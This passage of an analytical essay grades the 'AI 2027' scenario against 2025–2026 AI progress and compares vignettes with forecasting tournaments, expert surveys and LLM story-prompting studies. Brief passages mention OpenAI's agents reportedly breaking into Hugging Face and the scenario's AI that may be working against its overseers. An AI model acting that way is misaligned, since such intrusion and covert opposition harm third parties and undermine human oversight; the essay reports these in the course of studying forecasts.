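The team's members expected events to move more slowly than the story, so a pace below 1 does not mean that they were overconfident. A better comparison is with the pace their medians imply. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. If we take that as mid-2028, and AGI in the story as mid-2027, he expected an average pace of about 0.7. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and the story has one in March 2027, so he expected an average pace of about 0.4. Real progress in 2025 was therefore close to what Kokotajlo expected and faster than Lifland expected,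 although both could have expected the pace to change later.

### Predictions without numbers

The project also checked the text on 2025 and found most of its descriptions on schedule. Many were fairly safe predictions. The project itself says one long passage, on how companies train a chatbot to follow a written set of principles, was already true at publication. The other ratings in the last column here are rough judgements of how much could have gone wrong.

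| Description of 2025 | Result | Risk in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies train chatbots on written principles | Right | None, already true |
| Agents are impressive but unreliable, and the best are expensive | Broadly right | Low |
| Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Right | Medium |
| Developers keep updating models instead of finishing them | Probably right | Medium |
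| Programming agents work more like employees, taking instructions through Slack or Teams | Right, except for Slack and Teams | High |
| AI is a good hacker and could help terrorists make biological weapons | Roughly on schedule | Medium |
| Chatbots in public use cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 | Doubtful | Medium |
| The leading company has an AI that is great at helping AI research | Partly right, mainly for programming | High |
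| Its rivals are three to nine months behind | Wrong, the gap is zero to two months | High |

AI 2027's best result is its forecast for programming agents. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Personal assistants struggled to find users, as AI 2027 also predicted. The scenario could not have gotten both right just by assuming that all agents would improve together.

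Other grades are open to argument. The AI Futures Project treated OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to raise their safety levels as evidence that AI could help with biological weapons. A reader commenting on the grades objected that the companies had raised the levels as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter protection, and most of the studies concerned help for beginners. The doubtful grade on extreme incidents concerns xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. A footnote in "AI 2027" limits the prediction to behaviour that users did not encourage, and users had encouraged some of Grok's behaviour.

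Another reader noticed a conflict between the two kinds of grades. On the team's graph, Agent-1, the story's main AI of late 2025, seemed to need an 80% time horizon between a week and a month. No AI had come close to that, yet the project marked most of its statements about Agent-1 as correct. The descriptions are loose enough that a much weaker AI could fit many of them.

The clearest miss is the lead that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain, because the project now puts the gap among the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader doubted that any company leads, since different companies are ahead at different things. The reader also noted that companies now release their best models soon after building them, whereas OpenBrain keeps its best work to itself for months. One of the graders agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. Later dates support the reader, since Anthropic started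 using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April.

### The August 2026 update

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project published new grades. It put the pace at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them, and used 0.75 to shift the dates.

Part of the rise from 0.65 came from faster progress. By the spring, AI companies' revenue was further ahead of the story than before, and Lifland thought their valuations had caught up. In the story, the leading company reaches $1 trillion in April 2026, and Lifland compared that with prices on secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies. Official figures put OpenAI at $852 billion, still behind the story.

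But the project had also changed what it measured. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. It graded uplift from public and internal AI systems separately, and left out the computing budget of China's leading company for lack of data. The project has to drop old predictions at some point if the multiplier is to describe current progress. But the two headline figures are based on different sets of predictions, so comparing them doesn't show how much progress sped up. For that, the project would also need to publish the new figure calculated from the old list.

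The largest error was about how much the public cares about AI. The project's chosen survey showed no increase, though its staff felt people were talking about AI far more. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another copy of the August post, trusted the survey more. He pointed out that most people had ignored or dismissed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. One of the post's authors agreed that readers should trust the survey over his impressions. He also thought the project perhaps should have left public attention out of the pace calculation, because AI does not improve faster when more people notice it. That seems right, but the project should make such a decision before seeing the result, since leaving out the worst grade raises the average.

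The project thought the story's early 2026 section, on automated programming, was very accurate. The story was less accurate about mid-2026. In it, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research and builds a huge protected data centre for a single national effort. The project thinks it would have heard if this had happened. OpenBrain also has security good enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees by then, and the project doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic does. The story was more accurate about China's best models, which it has about six months behind. One copy of the post gives the real gap as about seven months and the other as about four.

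Kokotajlo gave these grades little weight in his own forecast, moving his date for automated programming one month earlier because of them. He was more impressed that the pace method and three versions of the project's model gave similar dates. However, these methods share evidence, because the model's three versions use time horizons, uplift and revenue, and the pace multiplier includes all of these. The same people also chose the inputs, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

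### The markers for the end of 2026

In February, the project listed four measures to watch and what the story implies for each by the end of 2026. These were the latest values in early October:

| Marker | Latest value | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year | $65 billion to $70 billion | Moderate: press reports with unnamed sources |
| Its valuation reaches $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion | Moderate: a price OpenAI is seeking |
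| Uplift in AI research reaches 1.9 | Unknown, with estimates for programming from 1.04 to 4 | Poor |
| 80% time horizon reaches about three work weeks | Unknown, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours | Poor |

**Revenue** is ahead of the story. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) gives the company's position at the end of July, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) gives a similar one for OpenAI. The figure for OpenAI needs some caution, because reports in August had put it at just over $40 billion. If Anthropic's is right, the industry took at most 16 months to reach a level that takes 21 months in the story, a pace of at least 1.3. (The story's own table gives $35 billion for 2026. That is revenue over the whole year, which fits with a rate of $55 billion by December.)

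OpenAI's **valuation** is behind the scenario's pace. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026) describes a deal that investors had not yet completed. The scenario's figure is also uncertain. The project's February post gives $2.5 trillion, but Lifland later said that the scenario shows $3 trillion for December 2026. If the valuation in the scenario grows at a constant rate from $1 trillion in April to $3 trillion in December, it passes $1.4 trillion in mid-June. If OpenAI completes the deal at $1.4 trillion in October, its pace will be about 0.8 times the scenario's.

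**Uplift** is probably still below the marker of 1.9, but nobody has measured it well enough to be sure, and the question may remain unsettled. METR found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The average answer in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 was 4 times as fast, but employees of an AI company may well overestimate. Kokotajlo's own estimate is 2. All of these figures concern programming, whereas the marker concerns AI software research as a whole. Researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run, so a company whose programmers work twice as fast will make much less than twice as much progress.

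The AI 2027 marker for **time horizons** is about 120 hours at 80% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even at 50% success, which is easier, going from 16 hours to 120 would take nearly three doublings. At about four months each, close to the rate in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), these would take until early 2027. This suggests that AI will miss the marker, but 16 hours is only a lower bound and METR has published no reliable figure for newer models.

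A reader also noticed that the project gives two targets for time horizons. On a path that matches the story's speed, the time horizon at the end of 2026 is three work weeks in the April 2025 model but about a work year in the newer one, which is roughly 2,000 hours, or about 17 times as long. An AI with a two-month time horizon would be ahead of schedule under the April 2025 model and far behind under the newer one, so the project should pick one model before it grades the result.

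Some of the story's other claims about 2026, such as the 10,000-person protest and the 30% rise in the stock market, will be easy to check in January.

### How far to trust the multiplier

The team is grading its own work and has a reputation to protect, but it has not obviously favoured itself. It kept the harsh grade for uplift, called its mid-2026 section a miss, and published a spreadsheet that lets outsiders redo the calculation. However, it also chose the categories, the weights and which predictions to drop, and these choices matter more than any single grade. Few outsiders have graded the full list. In March 2026, a reader asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro for its own figure and got 0.70, but this was not an independent check because the chatbot started from the project's 0.65 and adjusted it.

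The grades also cover only what graders can measure. Another reader noted that the project can score a benchmark precisely but can't grade a claim that an AI has the goals its developers intended until something goes badly wrong. The story's ending depends far more on whether that claim is true than on company revenue.

The method's biggest assumption is that everything in the story slows down together, but elections have fixed dates. In October 2027 of the story, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using an AI that may be working against them. At a pace of 0.75, this decision moves to August 2028, in the middle of a presidential election campaign. At 0.65, it moves to about March 2029, after a new president has taken office. Different people would make the decision, under different pressures, so the politics that follow in the story can't simply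 happen later.

Using a single multiplier also means assuming that the second half of the story will follow the first. A commenter on *Second Thoughts* described "AI 2027" as two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Good grades for 2025 and 2026 support the first story but provide much less evidence for the second, which requires AI to speed up AI research several times over. The blog's author thought that people who expect an explosion and people who expect gradual change make much the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland replied that useful evidence will appear earlier, but worried that people won't change their minds because none of it will be conclusive. The project's team doubts that anyone will know by the end of 2026 whether the explosion will begin in 2027.

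### Wrong, or only slow?

Almost any disappointing result could count as a delay, so critics and supporters need to agree in advance on which results would count against the scenario itself, not just its timing.

The leading company's margin already departs from a slowed-down version of the scenario. Slower progress should lengthen a lead, because a rival needs more time to make the same progress. At a pace of 0.65, OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months becomes about five to 14 months, so the real lead of zero to two months is even further from the slowed-down scenario than from the original. The error also affects the ending, which depends on the leader's head start.

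China's national AI project is harder to judge. The team called it a miss in August 2026, but AI 2027 sets it in mid-2026, so it would be due around December at a pace of 0.75 and in March 2027 at 0.65. If China still has no such project at the end of 2027, the pace would have to be below 0.45 for the event to be merely late. That is well under any overall figure the team has published, so it would then be fair to say that AI 2027 was wrong about China.

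Diverging multipliers would be a more general sign that the world is not just following the story slowly. If it were, revenue, valuations, time horizons and uplift should all give roughly the same pace, apart from measurement error. So far revenue is at 1.3 or more, while uplift was at 0.17 in the February grades. The project attributes the low figure for uplift to starting from the wrong level. If that is right, the pace for uplift should rise as the original error matters less. If revenue instead keeps pulling ahead through 2027 while uplift hardly grows, AI would be a product that earns a great deal but does little to improve itself, unlike the AI in "AI 2027".

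The most direct test is how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress after it takes over programming. In the story, superhuman coders make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress four times as fast. If a leading company no longer needs human programmers, and a year later its algorithms are improving less than 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, then the story is wrong about how AI research works, and changing its dates would not fix it. At a pace of 0.75, nobody can begin this test before August 2027.

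## How vignettes compare with other forecasting methods

The closest thing to a controlled test of thinking in scenarios took place in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Five university groups competed to forecast world events, sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that one group ran on its own forecasters. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned almost 1,600 people to scenario training, probability training or no training, with each course taking about 45 minutes. Everyone then put probabilities on events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and the researchers scored the 85 questions that closed that year.

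Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, take more possibilities seriously and lay them out in decision trees, which are diagrams of how events could branch. It also taught them not to predict too much change or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. Probability training taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence.

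Both courses helped. People with scenario training forecast more accurately than people with no training, and people with probability training did better still. If the two courses were equally good, a gap this large between them would appear by chance only about 2.6% of the time (p = .026). These are the Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, averaged over people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts, and teams:

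| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training improved forecasts in the first week and made almost no difference later. This may be because people have little information when a question is new, so imagining more outcomes helps, whereas later they can follow the news. The gains were modest even in the first week. Among people working alone, the scores were 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better).

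The gap between the two courses may not be real. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the same year, including only people who had answered more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved their scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 384 people, the analysis could have missed a small advantage for probability training. The researchers combined the two courses in the second year, so the two could no longer be compared.

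In Tetlock's earlier exercises, by contrast, imagining more futures made experts less accurate. They raised the probabilities of new futures without lowering the others enough, a mistake the tournament's course warned against. The two results are consistent if imagining alternatives helps people who also keep their probabilities coherent.

Nobody in the tournament had to write a story, and the questions stayed open for only about 100 days on average, whereas a vignette covers years and each event in it depends on earlier ones. The experiment therefore supports listing possibilities and giving them coherent odds, but we can't infer from it whether writing a vignette makes anyone a better forecaster.

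Evidence from a geopolitical forecasting tournament gives some reason to compare a vignette with similar past events. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters labelled the kind of reasoning behind their forecasts. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts explained by such comparisons were more accurate than the rest, while those explained by possible accidents and surprises were not. People may have used comparisons mainly on easier questions, so this doesn't prove that comparisons caused the accuracy.

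Past frequencies also have limits. One question in the first year was whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events had happened in a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, equivalent to a steady forecast of 15%. This was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone, equivalent to a steady 19%. One surprise proves little, but a method based on past frequencies will usually give surprises a low probability, including very important ones.

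Selecting accurate forecasters improved accuracy more than either training course did. For the second year, the researchers put the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their first-week score was 0.25, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with training (lower is better).

### From better forecasts to better decisions

Scenario planners mostly promise better decisions, and neither a tournament that scores probabilities nor the single case of Shell can test that promise. The experiment in which students recommended more brain scans after reading a longer list of diagnoses comes a little closer to testing it, because random assignment shows that the longer list caused the change. But recommending more scans isn't necessarily a better decision, since some patients need one and for others it wastes time and money.

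In a direct test, many planning teams would face the same decision, such as how much a hospital group should spend over five years on AI systems that read X-rays. Half the teams, chosen at random, would build and discuss scenarios, and the other half would spend the same time on ordinary planning. Judges who didn't know which teams had used scenarios would assess how well each plan coped with events that no team had seen, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a new law on liability.

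The tournament's scenario course included much of what scenario planners do. According to Chang and colleagues, it taught people to challenge assumptions, identify the main causes, and consider the best and worst cases. It also closely resembled training that intelligence agencies already used. So there is randomised evidence that a short course in these habits improves short-range forecasts. Better forecasts should help with some decisions, particularly when a small change in the odds changes the best choice.

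### Asking a language model for a story

Researchers can easily test storytelling on language models by asking a model the same question many times, both directly and as a story. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked ChatGPT, whose training data stopped at September 2021, about events in 2022. They asked either for a prediction or for a story set in the future, in which characters described what had happened to them. The stories made GPT-4's forecasts significantly more accurate.

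A larger test found the opposite. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models questions from Metaculus, along with summaries of news articles from before the answers were known. In the story version, each model wrote a script set on the day the question would be settled, in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discussed the result. The news summaries were the same in both versions. Here are the Brier scores for six of the models, doubled to match the 0-to-2 scale:

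| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| o3-pro | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The two models that forecast best when asked directly, o3 and o3-pro, lost the most accuracy when they forecast by telling a story. Only Qwen3-235B did slightly better with a story, and its improvement was smaller than the margin of error.

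However, the two prompts differed in more than storytelling. The direct prompt included instructions to consider what could raise or lower the forecast and to give a range before the final probability. The story prompt specified that the two forecasters are never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the characters sighed over a mistake. That wording may have caused part of the loss by encouraging overconfidence, since a character who is never wrong has little reason to give a probability such as 60%.

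Unlike Kokotajlo's vignettes, both story prompts place the characters after the event and have them report what happened, so the model can invent an ending without working out what leads to it. In a fairer test of vignettes, a model would write month by month from the present and give a probability only when it reached the deadline. Researchers would repeat this many times and count how often the event happened across the stories.

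Prompts that ask for scenario analysis without a story have also shown little benefit. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested several prompts of this kind, including one that combined hypothetical scenarios with a premortem, in which the forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. No prompt in the study made a significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts tested.

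These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. The results may also not carry over to people, who make mistakes for different reasons. But they do remove the argument that a good story must bring out knowledge that a direct question misses. In most of Lu's comparisons, the model failed to use information in a story that it could use when asked directly. Even without stories, individual AI systems were still losing to Metaculus's professional forecasters on shared questions as of May 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

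### Forecasts of the same AI quantities

To compare the methods on real AI questions, we have to match forecasts of the same quantity and note when each was made. Besides "AI 2027", two sources gave numbers we can check.

For the AI 2025 survey, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people around the end of 2024, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI's analysis describes them as fairly junior. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would have extremely bad effects. They were therefore not typical AI researchers, and many probably shared assumptions with the "AI 2027" team, which helped write the analysis.

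The other source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for their predictions. The institute reports the panel's figures for the end of 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

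| Quantity | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | AI 2027 | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | Around the end of 2024 | 88% | 81% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | AI 2027 | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | Around the end of 2024 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
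| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Expert panel | November–December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | AI 2027's model | April 2025 | About 120 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

The survey and panel figures are all medians, which gives them an advantage over a single team's forecast because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The figures from "AI 2027" also describe a path that its team thought was faster than the team's own median forecasts.

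Forecasters who answer later have an easier task. The experts gave their time-horizon forecasts about eight months before the deadline, whereas "AI 2027" came out 21 months before it. The same advantage can arise within one survey. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering the AI 2025 survey, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* found that people who answered afterwards generally predicted faster progress. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was well below the eventual score before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards. The final median of 40% was very close to the actual score of 40.7%, but it combined answers from before and after the announcement.

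The survey predicted SWE-bench Verified scores more accurately than "AI 2027" did, missing by about 7 percentage points a year ahead, while "AI 2027" missed by 10.5 points about three months ahead. "AI 2027" did much better on revenue, but it was written when more recent figures were available. The survey gave its participants a starting point of $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

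The old starting point explains only part of the survey's error. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion. People who generally expected very fast AI progress still underestimated how quickly the companies' revenue would grow. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when the figure was about 0.6%.

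The panel's forecast for programming quickly looked too low. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The leading models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 did improve on those models, but its score overstates how much AI as a whole had advanced.

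### What the time-horizon forecasts assumed

The panel's time-horizon forecast may prove too low as well. METR's best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, and there were 8.4 months left in the year, so the experts' median implies a doubling time of

8.4 / 1.18 = 7.1 months

This is almost exactly the long-run rate since 2019 and much slower than recent estimates of about four months. Extending the older trend would give the experts' median, whether or not they calculated it that way.

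On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had announced the model a month earlier, so attentive panelists could have guessed that the 1.5-hour figure was out of date. If the time horizon doubles every four months from May, it will be about 12 hours at the end of December, three and a half times the experts' median and a tenth of the figure from "AI 2027".

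The experts also gave a median date of 2030 for an 80% time horizon of eight hours, and the superforecasters gave 2028. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would end in September 2027 at the older trend of seven months each, or in February 2027 at four months each. Both dates are earlier than either group's median. Some panelists may have expected progress to slow, or doubted that METR would keep measuring such long tasks, but their median for the end of 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown.

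### Were the other forecasters calibrated?

The AI 2025 survey also allows a check on calibration, because participants could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Epoch AI counted how many ranges did:

| Question | Ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 87% |
| OSWorld (using ordinary programs) | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
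| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 70% |
| Companies' revenue | 58% |

On average, the forecasters' ranges contained the result about 77% of the time, close to the 80% that perfect calibration would give. But everyone was forecasting the same seven results, so a surprise in one made many people wrong at once. The ranges for revenue were clearly too narrow. For SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high, but the ranges usually contained the result, so a median can miss even when forecasters aren't overconfident.

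The survey's yes-or-no forecasts were less impressive. OpenAI rates the dangers of its own models from low to critical, and participants estimated whether each rating would rise in 2025. Their median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for AI acting independently, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these medians is

(0.32 + 0.25 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.52

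which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone on, but they show that people who forecast benchmark scores well may do worse on what those scores mean for the world.

### How experts have done over longer periods

Most of these forecasts looked about a year ahead, but an earlier tournament gives some idea of accuracy over three years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 questions the institute could score by 2025.

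Superforecasters and experts in the field both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores on that question are 1.91 and 1.67, close to the worst possible score of 2. Across this question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

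They were also too optimistic about some technologies, expecting green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than they did. Across all the questions the institute scored, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. When a good series of past data exists, it therefore makes sense to calculate the trend before consulting a panel or writing a story.

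People's accuracy on the scored short-range questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so it didn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, as the institute had hoped it would. Similarly, in the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected such machines later. These results are also a reason not to trust the later years of a vignette just because its early years came true.

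Long-range forecasts differ widely. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. Superforecasters gave 2047. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The "AI 2027" team's dates for automated programming are about 20 years earlier, but that is a much easier milestone.

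The 2050 date is also easy to misread, because it is conditional on AGI arriving this century. On that condition, the panel's medians give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel's median chance that AGI arrives this century is 80%, so an overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which falls around 2057. This later date is approximate, because the calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast.

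Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040 from 7.9 to 8.1 on a ten-point scale, and its superforecasters raised theirs from 7.5 to 7.9. An 8 means a technology as important as electricity.

### What each method leaves out

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether the US government will order it to stop training new models before the end of 2028.

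**A forecasting tournament** might give this a 12% chance. The company can use that number directly, and events will eventually help show how accurate the forecasters are. But somebody has to think of the question first, and forecasters get the most practice on questions that resolve quickly. The Metaculus questions in Lu's test took an average of 38 days to resolve. A record on such questions is better evidence of how well someone can forecast the fate of a law already before Congress than of a law nobody has proposed.

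**Trend extrapolation** can estimate when models will reach a level of ability that might alarm officials. It can't predict how the officials will react, because there is no useful trend in government orders to stop training. The estimate also depends on which trend the forecaster chooses, as the two doubling times for METR's results showed.

**A survey of experts** might have the same median of 12% and also show that a quarter of the experts said less than 3% and a quarter more than 40%. A company should prepare differently if experts disagree than if they all say 12%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A median alone hides both, and a survey doesn't explain what would lead to the order or what would follow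 it.

**Scenario planning** may show that the company couldn't pay its debts during a long pause. But it gives no odds, so the company can't use it to work out how much to spend on preparing.

**A vignette** might describe an accident in March 2028, a public campaign in April and the order in June. It would draw attention to consequences that the other methods are likely to miss, such as engineers leaving for countries where training is still legal. It can also show that the order would come too late to matter. But it gives no odds either, unless its writer adds them.

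Adding vignettes to a survey doesn't necessarily fix these weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute showed its panel three written scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a critical forum post, objected that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected much less progress had no suitable answer.

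The institute's format can be defended because "best match" lets each scenario stand for all the futures closest to it, so "slow" includes futures with hardly any progress. But a reader who sees a high figure for "slow progress" may think the panel expects the events in that scenario. Asking experts how other panelists would answer also doesn't give the probability of each future. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate, expect three in ten colleagues to describe it differently, and correctly answer 70% for the moderate scenario. The institute later reworded its report to match the question it had asked. A fourth option for futures much slower than all three scenarios would have answered most of the forum post's objection.

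## Turning vignettes into questions, warning signs and policy tests

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposed combining scenarios with forecasting tournaments, because scenarios usually come without odds and tournaments answer only narrow questions. Planners would write the scenarios and draw questions from them, and forecasters would estimate the odds.

Scoblic and Tetlock used four futures for China in 2050 that researchers at RAND had written, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so nobody can forecast 2050 directly. Analysts can instead write a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would hint at which future is emerging. For "Triumphant China", Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020,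 whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when China's global television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. If the odds on all three rose together, the US government might rethink its strategy before any of the events had happened.

Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. The question about growth passes this test, but "Will China threaten American interests?" fails it. Even a clear question can be uninformative. China's reported growth of about 5% for 2023 hardly counts against "Triumphant China", because growth above 10% was unlikely in all four futures.

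Intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop manoeuvres, since the 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock saw two problems with these lists: people who have imagined a scenario tend to notice evidence for it, and people are bad at judging which current events will matter. A study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that American diplomats often misjudged which events would prove important. Fixed criteria leave less room for wishful interpretation, and a varied cluster of questions keeps one striking event from determining the whole assessment.

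The journal *Foresight* reprinted Scoblic and Tetlock's article in 2021 with six commentaries, including those of the sceptics who stressed the difference between risk and uncertainty. Tetlock and Scoblic replied in the next issue that combining the methods was still best. The sceptics' distinction applies to only part of the proposal. Forecasters have a track record on short-range questions, but nobody has much of a track record at inferring a future decades away from the answers. That step is still a judgement, though a question cluster makes it visible.

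### An early trial

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried a version of the idea in 2020 on Foretell, a public forecasting site. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions between the United States and China rise and the AI industry booms. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms and tensions fall. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the industry declines.

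The team listed trends that would point towards each scenario, found measurements for them, and asked the crowd to forecast the measurements. It then compared each forecast with a projection from past data. For example, the crowd expected trade between the two countries to reach $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The team divided this gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a "trend departure" of 0.9.

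The team concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, with a mild lean towards the one in which AI booms. On those two variables, that is the scenario closest to what 2025 brought. One success among three scenarios is weak evidence, though, and the method could easily have given a different answer. The table adds up the departures, counting each one for or against a scenario according to the team's own list:

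| Trend | Departure | Tense balance | Virtually integrated | Domestic and securitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Defence spending on AI research | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Commercial spending on AI research | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | not used | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Remote technology work | 5.2 | not used | +5.2 | −5.2 |
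| Total | | 1.0 | 4.3 | −4.3 |

"Virtually Integrated" comes out well ahead, but only because the pandemic had sent so many programmers home. Page and colleagues chose not to calculate totals like these because they thought errors in choosing and weighting the trends would outweigh any insight. That was wise, but it meant the final step relied on their own judgement.

### Integrated strategic forecasting

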